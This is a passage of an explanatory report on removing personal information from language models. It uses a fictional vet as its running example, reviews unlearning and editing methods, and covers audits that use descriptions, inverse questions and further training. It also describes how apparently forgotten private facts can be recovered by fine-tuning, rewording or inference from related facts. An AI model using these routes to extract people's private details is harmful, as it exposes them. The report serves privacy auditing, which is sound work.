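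RWKU also includes reverse questions, whose answer is the person. Consistency-aware editing reduced the score on these from 0.88 to 0.30, and MEMIT reduced it to 0.48. On simple questions, they reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.09 and 0.16, respectively. The edited models therefore kept about a third to a half of their ability to name the person, but much less of their ability to recall facts from the name.

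That is still a much larger effect in reverse than Xu and colleagues found. Erasing may be easier than inserting, because any disturbance can spoil an old answer, while a new one has to be exactly right. Part of the drop may be general damage, since the model also lost about a fifth of its score on related facts. Han and colleagues themselves report that the method does worse when a question doesn't mention the name.

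The choice of token for computing the keys could matter here. Han and colleagues compared the last token of the name with the last token of the whole prompt. In tests on ten people, using the prompt's last token gave a score of 14.2 on facts about the person, against 12.9 for the name's, and also did slightly more damage to related facts. Since a prompt has a last token even when it contains no name, a developer could use that token to compute keys for descriptions of Ilse, with "I don't know" as the target answer. However, the prompts in this experiment were all about a named person.

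Ilse isn't famous enough to have a Wikidata entry, so the facts would have to come from her or from questioning the model. Han and colleagues found that prompts written by ChatGPT worked about as well as those based on Wikidata, but ChatGPT would first need some information about the person.

### Making a token less likely

The method in *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) starts from the text that the model should not produce. It is designed for strings such as email addresses, web addresses and social security numbers. For example, a model might complete the prompt "Contact David Lewis at" with a real address from its training data. To block the address, REVS targets only its two rarest tokens, because nobody can reconstruct the whole string without them.

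Multiplying a neuron's fixed pattern by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. REVS uses this in four steps:

- It finds the layers in which the target token already ranks high for the prompt.
- In each of those layers, it takes the most active neurons and picks the ones that favour the target token most.
- It lowers the target's score in the neuron's vocabulary scores and converts them back into a pattern of weights.
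- It repeats this until the token ranks low enough or it has edited a maximum number of neurons.

The conversion back is approximate because the pattern contains far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Lowering one token's score therefore slightly changes the scores of others.

Ashuach and colleagues scored each string by how far its best-hidden target token fell in the model's predictions, with 100 meaning the token was no longer among the 100 most likely. For social security numbers that they had trained Llama 3 8B to memorise, the average score was 98.9, falling to 89.7 on prompts the method had not used. The model still reproduced 82 per cent of the numbers it was meant to keep. Real email addresses were harder to hide. The method scored 59.7 on them and left 66 per cent of the other addresses intact. A version of MEMIT adapted for this task scored slightly higher on the targeted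 addresses, at 63.6, but kept only 25 per cent of the others.

REVS could suit Ilse's case better than an edit keyed to her name. A developer could use the prompt "The vet in Oldermark is" and target tokens from "Ilse Marend". Since REVS changes what a neuron adds and not what activates it, the edit would apply to any description that activates the same neurons. But another description might activate other neurons, and a neuron that adds "Il" might do so for everybody called Ilse, so editing it could affect them too. Ashuach and colleagues didn't test the method on names. A similar side effect may partly explain why their model lost 18 per cent of the social security numbers it was meant to keep, since different numbers can share tokens.

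### Targeting the representation of a person

Mahmood and colleagues aim at the model's representation of a person instead of separate facts or tokens. Their method, the Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF), first looks for a direction in the activations that distinguishes the person from others. They wrote 5,824 prompts about 11 musicians, including Beyoncé and the band Queen. For each prompt, they averaged the MLP activations over all the tokens and standardised them. The direction for one musician is

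d = mean(activations for that musician) − mean(activations for others)

The direction d depends on which other people are used for comparison. Suppose the model has three features, for "vet", "Oldermark" and "Ilse Marend", with average activations of 2, 2 and 3 on prompts about Ilse. If the comparison prompts are about other Oldermark vets, with activations of 2, 2 and 0, d is (0, 0, 3). A description that activates only "vet" and "Oldermark" has no component along d. If the comparison prompts are about musicians, with activations of zero, d is (2, 2, 3). The same description then has a component along d almost half as large as Ilse's, but so does every other Oldermark vet.

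Mahmood and colleagues compared each musician mainly with the other ten, and all their prompt templates contain the musician's name, so the name itself is part of what separates the two groups. But the directions were clearest in the middle and later layers, where a model might also have identified the person a description refers to. If the model represents Ilse the same way there whether a prompt names her or describes her, damping d would affect both cases.

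#### Damping and distillation

The second stage splits the activations h at a token into a part along d and a part at right angles to it, and reduces only the part along d. The amount depends on z, which measures how unusually large that part is, in standard deviations. The fraction to remove is

1 / (1 + e^(−1.6(z − 3)))

At z = 1 this removes 4 per cent of the part along d, at z = 3 half, and at z = 5 about 96 per cent. The gate should therefore have little effect on most text and act strongly when the activations resemble those for the chosen person. The weights are unchanged at this stage, so removing the extra component would restore the original model.

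The third stage trains the weights to imitate the result. Whenever the gate opens, the software saves the prompt, the damped model's response and the original model's response. It then trains LoRA matrices in the attention heads with the loss

L = L_DPO + 0.03 L_fact + 0.02 L_name + 0.03 L_KL + 5 L_EWC

L_DPO makes the damped response more likely relative to the original one, and L_fact penalises the original factual answer. The last two terms limit changes to the model's predictions on unrelated prompts and to the weights most important for those predictions. After training, the developer removes the damping component.

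None of these terms compares the new model's activations with the damped ones. The training rewards the model for producing similar text, which the model could do while still representing the person along d. Mahmood and colleagues therefore measured the activations separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations had shifted 5.9 times as much on prompts about the forgotten musicians as on unrelated prompts. The change was selective, but activations can shift without losing the information about who the person is.

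#### The penalty on the name

The remaining term, L_name, applies to the tokens of the person's name. At each position in the damped response, the software adds up the probabilities of up to 12 name tokens. If the total is p, the penalty is

−log(1 − p)

averaged over the response. It is 0.69 when the name tokens have a total probability of one half and 0.01 when they have a total of 1 per cent. For Ilse, the tokens would be "Il", "se", "Mar" and "end".

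Training can reduce this penalty without affecting how the model identifies her. Suppose that after a description of her, the later layers give "Il" a score of 6 and the best alternative a score of 4. Subtracting 4 from the score for "Il" lowers it to 2, so the model chooses the alternative, but the computation that produced the 6 can stay the same. The model could still use her identity as a hidden step towards another answer, as Claude used "spider" to work out the number of legs. It could also call her Pieter Marend's daughter, without using her first name.

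Mahmood and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time, which shows how much the results depend on this term. They measured how often responses contained the name, and a ratio called EL10, which is the probability of words associated with the person over the first ten tokens of the answer, divided by the same probability before unlearning. With the full loss, no responses contained the name and EL10 was 0.066. Without the name penalty, 3.3 per cent contained it and EL10 rose to 1.275, so the associated words were more likely than in the original model. Without the penalty on facts, EL10 was 1.098. Damping and DPO alone were therefore not enough to produce the low values.

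EL10 is meant to reveal what the model still holds internally, but it measures output probabilities. It uses keywords about the person and adds pieces of the name when there are too few keywords, so the name penalty can lower it directly. It is still a stricter measure than counting names. Five of the ten models trained with ERUF had both a low naming rate and an EL10 ratio below 1. In Qwen 8B, only 3.3 per cent of responses contained the name, but the associated words were 11 times as likely as before.

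Tests that leave out the name have the same problem. ERUF reduced recovery of the musicians on indirect prompts from 64 to 20 per cent. However, the test counts a response as a recovery if it contains the name or enough associated keywords, or if the model gives tokens associated with the person too high a probability. A model that still recognises the person can therefore pass by avoiding those words.

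A tester could instead describe Ilse, give a numbered list of vets and ask only for the matching number. The name penalty doesn't apply directly to an answer such as "3". However, the list puts her name back into the prompt, which can trigger edits keyed to it. A wrong number therefore wouldn't prove that the model had failed to recognise her from the description alone.

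## What tests without the name find after unlearning

Suppose a tester asks an unlearned model "What is Ilse Marend's job?" and the model answers "I don't know." That shows only how the model responds to her name. The model might still name her when given a description, and to check this the tester needs name-free probes, which refer to her only by description, clue or relation.

| Kind of probe | Example for Ilse |
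|---|---|
| Alias | Where does Illie M. work? |
| Descriptor | Which woman born in 1968 works as a vet in Oldermark? |
| Relation clue | Who took over Pieter Marend's animal clinic? |
| Masked name | X, a vet in Oldermark, went bankrupt in 2009. Who is X? |
| Reverse question | Whose practice in Oldermark went bankrupt in 2009? |

An alias test is the easiest of these for an unlearned model to pass, because the alias may trigger an edit keyed to the full name. Similarly, most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same entity cell.

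### Musicians without their names

Mahmood and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with 1,474 prompts, most of them indirect, about 11 musicians. They compared their method, ERUF, which damps a person's direction in the activations, with several others. These included SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, and ReGLU, which uses the model's representations to guide LoRA training. The table shows the percentage of answers they counted as recovering the musician.

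| Kind of probe | Before unlearning | SimNPO | ReGLU | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 88.9 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 22.5 |
| Descriptor | 69.7 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 21.3 |
| Relation clue | 79.0 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 15.5 |
| Masked name | 40.0 | 38.2 | 63.6 | 21.7 |
| All prompts | 63.9 | 74.6 | 72.1 | 20.2 |

After unlearning with ReGLU, the model had a higher recovery rate than the original model when the prompt left out the musician's name, even though only 1.5 per cent of its answers in a separate test contained the name. A test with the name can therefore be misleading. SimNPO's failure was easier to see, since 72.7 per cent of its answers in that separate test still contained the name.

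However, "recovery" doesn't mean that the model named the musician. Mahmood and colleagues also reported how often the answers to descriptor probes contained the name or an alias:

| Model | Counted as recovery | Contains the name or an alias |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 69.7 | 18.8 |
| SimNPO | 85.9 | 25.3 |
| ReGLU | 81.8 | 4.0 |
| ERUF | 21.3 | 9.7 |

ReGLU did better than ERUF by the second measure. The two measures disagree because an answer can count as a recovery without containing the name or an alias. Such an answer counts if it contains at least 15 per cent of a list of keywords about the person, or if the model gives tokens associated with the person an average probability of at least 2 per cent over the first eight steps.

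Suppose the list for Ilse has ten keywords, including "vet" and "Oldermark". The answer "I don't know any vet in Oldermark" contains two of them, or 20 per cent, so it counts as a recovery even though the model has only repeated words from the question. The probability rule can count an answer as a recovery even if it contains none of the keywords.

The prompts may also keep the naming rate low. In a related test, one sample descriptor prompt asks which category of music fits a South Asian vocalist known for romantic Bollywood songs. A model can answer that without identifying Arijit Singh, and even if it does identify him, the question doesn't call for his name. The recovery rate probably overstates how often the model identifies somebody in Ilse's position, and the naming rate may understate it. Asking directly for the name would measure this more clearly.

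ERUF also did worse on questions that other researchers wrote. On RWKU questions about four of the musicians, the average score fell from 0.74 to 0.36 for ordinary questions but only from 0.79 to 0.60 for fill-in-the-blank ones.

Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that all these measures are proxies and that ERUF can suppress related musicians whom the model should still recall. Recovery may therefore have fallen partly because the model became less likely to discuss musicians in general. They also used models with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and rounding can affect unlearning. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which rounding an unlearned model's weights restored some of the forgotten knowledge.

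### Reverse questions

A reverse question has one correct answer, the person's name, so it avoids the keyword problem. *RWKU* (2024) covers 200 famous people with 13,131 probes, including 6,984 adversarial ones worded to get around the unlearning. In tests on RWKU by Han and colleagues, consistency-aware editing and MEMIT both weakened answers to reverse questions much less than answers to simple ones.

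These results lack a baseline. Famous people appear throughout the training data, so researchers can't test how often a model that never read about them would guess correctly. In *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025) avoided this problem by using fictional people. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on personal details such as phone numbers, bank accounts, occupations and diseases, then made it forget some of them. They also trained a model that never saw the details to be forgotten.

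The direct questions give a name and ask for a detail, and the inverted questions reverse the relationship. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model gave the correct personal information. Utility measures how well the model answers other questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Direct | Reworded | Inverted | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
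| PERMU | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12.3 | 0.55 |
| PERMUtok | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 13.7 | 18.9 | 10.5 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 28.8 | 36.3 | 14.5 | 0.08 |

PERMU looks as good as a model never trained on the data when tested only with direct questions, but it reveals about eight times as much as that model on inverted questions. The never-trained model still scores above zero because some details, such as the username "einar.svedberg", give away the answer.

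Part of the gap probably arises because PERMU and PERMUtok both start from questions that contain the person's name. PERMU adds noise to the model's representation of the name, which makes the model respond as if it didn't recognise the person, and then trains the model towards that response. PERMUtok replaces tokens of the name instead. Replacing tokens with very similar ones gave the 4.5 per cent in the table, while completely different ones gave 12.6 per cent. Parii and colleagues suggest that using similar tokens affects the underlying concept more than the exact wording, but they didn't test this explanation.

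A low inverted score may also mean that the model could never answer such questions. Parii and colleagues applied PERMUtok to four sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Model size | Direct, before → after | Inverted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 94.9 → 0.8 | 12.0 → 8.0 |
| 7 billion | 99.3 → 2.5 | 24.5 → 15.0 |
| 14 billion | 99.8 → 1.0 | 71.0 → 5.5 |
| 32 billion | 99.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 3.5 |

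After unlearning, the smallest model kept two-thirds of its earlier ability, while the 14-billion-parameter model kept less than a tenth. The smallest model's 8 per cent therefore looks better than it is when compared with the 7-billion-parameter model's 15 per cent.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, found a similar gap in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They trained the models on 60 fictional people and then made them forget five. One method, MMUN-Lang, changes only the weights in the language part that matter most for the people to be forgotten. After this method was applied, the three sizes of Qwen3-VL were tested on facts they had previously recalled in both directions. From smallest to largest, they could still supply the attribute from the name 17, 40 and 4 per cent of the time, and the name from the attribute 67,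 100 and 60 per cent of the time.

These percentages come from few facts, since only five people were forgotten. The pattern also doesn't hold in every model, so a tester can't predict the result in one direction from the result in the other. In another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same method left 42 per cent of correct answers about attributes but only 12 per cent about identities.

Sun and colleagues also tested the models before training them on any of the people. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 14 per cent of its identity questions correctly before training, 70 per cent after training, and 15 per cent after unlearning with a version of the method that changes the vision part of the model. That unlearning also lowered its score on attributes of the people it was meant to remember from 100 to 63 per cent. Gentler unlearning of the 4-billion-parameter model preserved 94 per cent of those attributes but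 left its identity score at 49 per cent, compared with 21 per cent before training.

### Attributes that many people share

The details that remain after unlearning are often quasi-identifiers. Across 15 of Sun and colleagues' experiments, the models could still give a forgotten person's gender 100 per cent of the time, their medication 99 per cent and their nationality 83 per cent. They could give addresses and identity numbers, which were unique, 32 and 31 per cent of the time.

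The models may have guessed those attributes without still linking them to the person. Of the 60 fictional people, 41 took no medication, so a model that always answered "none" would usually be right. Parii and colleagues found that occupations, diseases and treatments were the hardest details to remove, with 6 to 9 per cent remaining under PERMUtok. They attribute this to the many associations such words have, but the words are also easier to guess than a phone number.

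A model that describes Ilse as a woman living in Oldermark may be guessing from her first name and from where other Marends live. Guessing is a much less likely explanation if the model produces her name from a description that fits nobody else.

### Coverage of the forget set

A method can only train against the facts and descriptions that its forget set contains or resembles. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with five unlearning algorithms. It started with forget sets about a person and replaced growing shares of them to cover more of what the model knew. Forgetting improved with each increase in coverage for most of the algorithms. Just adding more questions didn't help much, because many of them covered the same facts. Very large forget sets also did more damage to the model's other abilities.

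Li and colleagues show how much the choice of questions can matter. They applied NPO to people in RWKU, once with their own forget set, whose questions lead from details to the person's name, and once with a set that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia.

| Forget set used with NPO | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions | Related people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
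| GPT-4, from Wikipedia | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The same algorithm barely worked with the first forget set and removed much more with the second. But with the second set, the model also lost much of its knowledge of related people, and the adversarial score remained well above the ordinary one. The sets differ in more than coverage, so the comparison doesn't show that the direction of the questions caused the improvement.

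A developer who asks a model to write its own forget set also has to check that set. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compared model-written questions about 20 fictional authors with the 400 questions used to teach the model about them. The researchers discarded questions whose answers the model didn't reproduce reliably, which cut the set from 757 questions to 300 but made it match the original facts better overall. Many of the discarded questions were about things the model had made up.

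### Finding out what the model holds

Nobody has a list of the original facts about Ilse, so the developer first has to find out which facts about her the model stores. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes a test called WikiMem that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. The tester writes a sentence such as "Ilse Marend's occupation is vet" and compares its probability with those of versions that contain wrong occupations.

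The raw probabilities would favour common occupations, so Staufer also uses similar-looking names, such as "Elis Marned". For each occupation v, the score is

(average of −log P for similar names) − (−log P for Ilse)

where P is the probability of the whole sentence. Staufer's full formula also includes a generic "this person", but at the setting used in the study that term cancels out. Here is an invented example:

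| Occupation | −log P, similar names | −log P, Ilse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet | 31 | 27 | 4 |
| Teacher | 27 | 26.5 | 0.5 |
| Baker | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The model assigns "teacher" a higher probability than "vet" for Ilse (a lower −log P), but it gives "teacher" a high probability for everyone. Her name raises the probability of "vet" the most, which suggests that the model has learned her job.

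Staufer tested five facts about each of 200 people, with 100 wrong values for comparison. A fact counted as memorised only if the true value scored highest in all eleven wordings of the sentence. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8 per cent of the facts about well-known people and 22.4 per cent of those about lesser-known people. The figure for well-known people rose above 80 per cent if a fact counted when the true value scored highest in any one wording.

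The stricter count could miss a fact about Ilse that a user can obtain by rewording a question. The looser count could mistake a lucky guess for a remembered fact. By chance, the correct value has about a 1 per cent probability of ranking first among 101 values for one wording, but up to about a 10 per cent probability of doing so at least once in eleven wordings. A tester who uses the looser count should therefore test invented people in the same way for comparison.

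Llama 3.1 8B had memorised at least one of the five facts for 97 of the 100 lesser-known people, but Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, had done so for only 54. All of these people have entries in Wikidata, so they are better documented than Ilse. A model might have memorised nothing about her, so a test after unlearning could seem to show success whatever the developer had done.

WikiMem starts with a name and tests whether the model links it to a fact. Staufer didn't try the reverse, which would keep a description fixed and compare names. That test would show whether "vet in Oldermark" makes "Ilse Marend" more likely, even if the model never writes her name.

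### Recovery by further training

Training an unlearned model a little more can show whether facts were removed or only suppressed. If training on a few examples brings back many other facts, those facts were probably still in the weights. Deeb and Roger posed this question in their 2024 paper, "Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?", and later researchers have applied the test to personal data.

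In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on news articles and on personal details from the emails of Enron, a former US energy company. They applied 19 unlearning methods, then asked the models for details such as a named person's email address. They then trained each model on 50 examples and asked again. The table shows the percentage of details the models revealed when the forget set was a fifth of the personal data.

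| Model | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5 | 60.6 |
| Retrained without the personal data | 0.02 | 13.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 54.3 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 56.8 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 18.3 |

Even the original model gave only 14.5 per cent of the details when asked directly, so the direct questions missed most of what it could produce. The retrained model's 13.1 per cent shows how much a model can get from the 50 examples and guesswork. Many email addresses probably follow a pattern that a model can learn from a few cases.

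After further training, those two models differ by 47.5 percentage points. NPO left 43.7 of those points, or 92 per cent, so by this measure it removed very little of what it suppressed. RMU, which changes a model's internal activations instead of its answers, left much less, but the model's score on questions about the news articles fell from 27 to 8.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the original, retrained and NPO models went through the 50 examples three times and the gradient ascent, DPO and RMU models ten times. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for NPO, which had only three passes, and in a second test on the birth dates and birthplaces of fictional authors. In that test, NPO's score rose from 6 to 38 per cent after further training, while the retrained model's rose from 0 to 2 per cent.

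Another result points to suppression. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the personal data, the model revealed 0.5 per cent of the details in that fifth and 0.4 per cent of the rest, which the developer had not included in the forget set. It seems to have stopped answering this type of question about anyone. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that different people's details change the weights in similar ways. They also found that most methods mainly changed the last layers and left the middle ones largely unchanged.

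*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports that researchers could recover supposedly forgotten private information without further training, using the scores that an unlearned model gives to possible next tokens. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares the information about the forget set inside the original and unlearned models, and separates what unlearning erased from what both models still share.

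Facts that training does not bring back may still be in the model, since different examples or more training might recover them. Chen and colleagues also put the person's name in every question, so their results don't show how much of the model's ability to name a person from a description remains after unlearning.

### An audit for Ilse Marend

A test of that path needs three models: the intact one, the unlearned one, and one that never saw the documents in Ilse's forget set. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that the developer holds both the original and the unlearned model, while an outsider can question only the deployed one. An outsider could at best compare its answers about Ilse with its answers about invented vets. Since training the third model usually costs too much, the developer could train smaller models with and without her documents, or add fictional people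 to the training data beforehand and test the unlearning method on them.

With web search turned off, the tester starts with "a woman" and adds one detail at a time. At each step, the tester words the description in 100 ways, asks the model who the person is, and counts the answers that give Ilse's first name or surname. The results in the table are invented and show four possible outcomes for the unlearned model.

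| Details given | Intact | Never trained | Unlearned: close match | Unlearned: little change | Unlearned: gap in coverage | Unlearned: name blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + born in 1968 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + lives in Oldermark | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| + vet | 64 | 2 | 3 | 58 | 4 | 0 |
| + bankrupt in 2009 | 75 | 8 | 7 | 70 | 52 | 0 |

The never-trained model sometimes answers "Marend" because its training data included the fact that Pieter Marend founded the town's animal clinic. An unlearned model with nearly the same scores passes this part of the audit, although a user can still get her surname in 7 answers out of 100.

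If the unlearned model scores close to the intact model on these tests, it can still name Ilse Marend from a description of her. If the same model can't answer "What is Ilse Marend's job?", the developer has probably changed only how it responds to her name.

A jump from 4 to 52 when the tester adds the bankruptcy suggests that the forget set covered her job and town but not the newspaper story. The developer could add descriptions based on that story to the forget set and run the unlearning again.

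A model that had never read about Ilse would produce her surname occasionally, so zeros throughout may mean that the developer blocked the name, as the penalty on name tokens in ERUF does. To check, the tester can ask a question whose answer isn't a name, such as when the Oldermark vet born in 1968 went bankrupt. If the unlearned model answers "2009" much more often than the never-trained one, it still connects her description with her bankruptcy.

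If the intact model had also scored close to zero, the audit would provide little evidence about the unlearning. That model might have learned nothing about Ilse, or it might have learned her job and town but be unable to infer her name from them. The WikiMem test could help distinguish these two cases.

A model may name Ilse from some combinations of details but not from others, so adding details in a single order can miss a combination that produces her name. Five details have only 31 possible combinations, so the tester should try all of them. The tester should also use many different wordings. If none of 100 independent answers names her, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, and answers to similar wordings aren't fully independent.

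The tester should also ask about Pieter Marend and the other vets in Oldermark. If the unlearned model can no longer name them from their descriptions, its low score for Ilse may come from general damage.

Finally, the developer trains copies of all three models on the same 50 descriptions of other people, each followed by the person's name, and repeats the test with all five details. Suppose the intact model now names Ilse 80 per cent of the time, the never-trained model 10 per cent, and the model with the blocked name 66 per cent. The share of the original link that has come back is

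(66 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.8

At least 80 per cent of the model's ability to name her, measured against the never-trained model, remained in its weights when it scored zero.

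## Rebuilding erased facts from the facts that remain

Suppose a developer removes from a model the fact that Ilse Marend lives in Oldermark, so thoroughly that further training doesn't restore it. The model may still contain the facts that she is married to Jonas and that Jonas lives in Oldermark. It may also contain the facts that she runs the animal clinic her father founded and that the clinic is in Oldermark. Anyone who gets either pair of facts from the model can work out where she probably lives. Her town alone provides 9 of the roughly 23 bits of information needed to identify her in her country.

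### Deep unlearning

To prevent this, the developer has to remove some supporting facts along with the target fact. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) call this deep unlearning and define it formally in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's knowledge as a set K of facts, each of which links two things by a relation, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). Another set, R, contains rules for deriving facts from other facts. For example, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child.

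The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains every fact in K and every fact that somebody could derive from K by applying the rules repeatedly. If an unlearning method removes a set of facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Fully unlearning a fact means that nobody can derive it from the facts that remain. Superficial unlearning removes only the fact itself. For example, a model might no longer state that Wyatt is Camila's child, but still state that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Someone could then infer the erased fact from those two.

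Deleting everything the model knows would also satisfy the definition, so Wu and colleagues look for minimal sets, in which every deletion is necessary. If the rules include "married couples live in the same town" and "people live in the town where they work", there are four minimal sets for Ilse's town. Each contains the target fact, one of the two facts in the chain through Jonas, and one of the two facts in the chain through the clinic.

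Wu and colleagues compare a method's deletions with the minimal set they match best. Their recall score is the share of that set that the method removed, and their accuracy score is the share of all other facts that the model kept. If a developer removes Ilse's town and her marriage but neither fact about the clinic, the recall score is two-thirds, and her town still follows from the clinic. In principle, any score below 1 means that somebody can still derive the target, because blocking every derivation requires removing at least one complete minimal set. (In practice, the researchers search only a sample of the minimal sets, so they may underestimate the score.)

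The researchers tested four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on models with up to 8 billion weights. The models had learned 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictional people, and 48 rules connected the relationships. They tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time.

Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little damage, but no method averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. With recall of at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77. Removing a single fact, even incompletely, therefore made the model lose almost a quarter of the other facts it had learned about these people. One reason is that blocking every derivation of one fact could require more than ten deletions. The damage was greatest among facts closely related to the target. At the same level of recall, the two largest models kept more than 80 per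 cent of the biographical facts after gradient ascent, but only about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

### Inferences that are only probable

Family relationships can be deduced from each other with certainty, but the town where Jonas lives is only good evidence of where Ilse lives, since some couples live apart. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), Wei, Niu and colleagues therefore replaced fixed rules with a judgement of how strongly the remaining facts support the erased one.

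The researchers chose 200 target facts that the model already knew from YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each target, they looked for chains of up to three facts that connected the same two entities. They asked the model whether each fact in a chain was true, allowing "unknown" as an answer, and kept the facts it confirmed with enough confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly those facts alone supported the target. If the rating falls from 4 before unlearning to 1 afterwards, the effectiveness of the unlearning is 0.75.

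In most of their experiments, unlearning was at least 20 per cent less effective by this measure than when they considered only the target fact. In one case, a model was no longer confident that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. It retained the facts that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building. The judge could infer from these two facts that the firm designed the building, although they don't prove it.

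Results for the same method varied widely between models. On Llama 3 8B, NPO with LoRA had an effectiveness of 0.69 for the target alone and 0.59 with the supporting facts, and it left the model's answers to 94 per cent of neighbouring questions unchanged. On Qwen2.5-7B, it had almost no effect by either measure. Another method reached 0.66 on Llama with the supporting facts, but it changed about 85 per cent of the model's answers to neighbouring questions, so the inference had become harder partly because the model had lost so much other knowledge.

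The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets. However, the judge is given the target and only has to assess the evidence for it. Somebody who doesn't know where Ilse lives would also have to find the right chain, so the ratings may overstate how easily people could discover her town. On the other hand, Wei and colleagues looked only for chains of entities in YAGO3-10, and a model may have learned others.

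### Questions that pass through the erased fact

Multi-hop questions can show whether a model still uses an erased fact without stating it. For example, the answer to "Which river flows through the town where Ilse Marend lives?" depends on her town, but the model can give it without naming the town. If the model answers correctly, it may have kept the erased fact, or it may have inferred her town from facts about Jonas or the clinic.

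*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests six unlearning methods on three models, using questions with six logical structures. One structure is a chain, as in the river question. Other questions require the model to rule out alternatives until one answer is left, or to reason backwards from a consequence that doesn't hold. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B lost after unlearning, so higher numbers mean more forgetting.

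| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72 | 83 | 33 | 89 |
| NPO | 72 | 61 | 31 | 27 |
| RMU | 22 | 33 | 81 | 11 |

Which question structure is hardest to block depends on the method. After NPO, the model still answers backwards questions well, which a developer who tested it only with direct questions would miss. Gradient ascent blocks backwards questions better than any other kind. Elimination questions narrow down the possible answers, which may partly explain why accuracy on them persisted after the first two methods.

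The researchers then took questions that the unlearned models no longer answered correctly and tried to recover the answers with three techniques that give a model no new facts. The models recovered a larger share of multi-hop answers than direct ones in 40 of the 54 comparisons across three models, six methods and three techniques, although the difference was often small. After NPO on Qwen3-32B, for example, one technique recovered 47 per cent of the multi-hop answers and 39 per cent of the direct ones.

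In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) found a different weakness. Their method, NEDS, combines NPO on the target fact with ordinary training on about ten related facts. They trained the model only with direct questions about Wikidata facts and tested it with other kinds of questions. In the next table, 0 means the model's answers contain all the wording of the correct ones, and 1 means they contain none of it.

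| Model | Direct | Multi-hop | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

NEDS blocked the multi-hop questions almost completely, but Mistral kept more than two-thirds of its earlier score on the inverse questions. The inverse result agrees with the RWKU tests, where edited models kept much of their ability to name a person from a description. For Ilse, a developer would need to test both types of question.

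### Choosing which facts to remove

A developer who wants to block every inference could remove all the supporting facts, but many of them are about other people or places. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to remove as few as possible. Their method, DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), searches for chains of supporting facts, checks them, and chooses the smallest set of facts whose removal breaks every chain.

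The search for Ilse's town would start with a prompt for facts related to her. The software collects the people, places and other things mentioned in the model's answer. It also reads the model's middle layers for things that are represented there but not written, using the technique with which Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in Claude's activations. This might turn up Jonas even if he isn't in the answer. The software queries the model about how each new entity is related to Ilse, then repeats the process from that entity. At the last permitted step, it checks only whether the model connects each entity to Oldermark.

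Reading the middle layers of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, raised the number of valid chains DUMIC found from 828 to 1,376, and the share of target facts with at least one chain from 76 to 93 per cent. But a search of a reference collection of facts found 2,794 chains that the model could support, so DUMIC probably missed many.

The checking step is necessary because a connection isn't always evidence. Jonas might be connected to Oldermark only because he was born there. A language model therefore judges, without using outside knowledge, whether the facts in each chain together support the target. The software then gives the original model a multiple-choice question about each fact in the remaining chains, and keeps the fact only if the model answers correctly and with enough confidence.

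The last step treats the facts as links in a network with Ilse at one end and Oldermark at the other. The cost of deleting a link is the model's confidence in that fact. Wang and colleagues use confidence as a rough measure of how much the model would lose. Suppose the costs for Ilse are:

| Fact | Cost |
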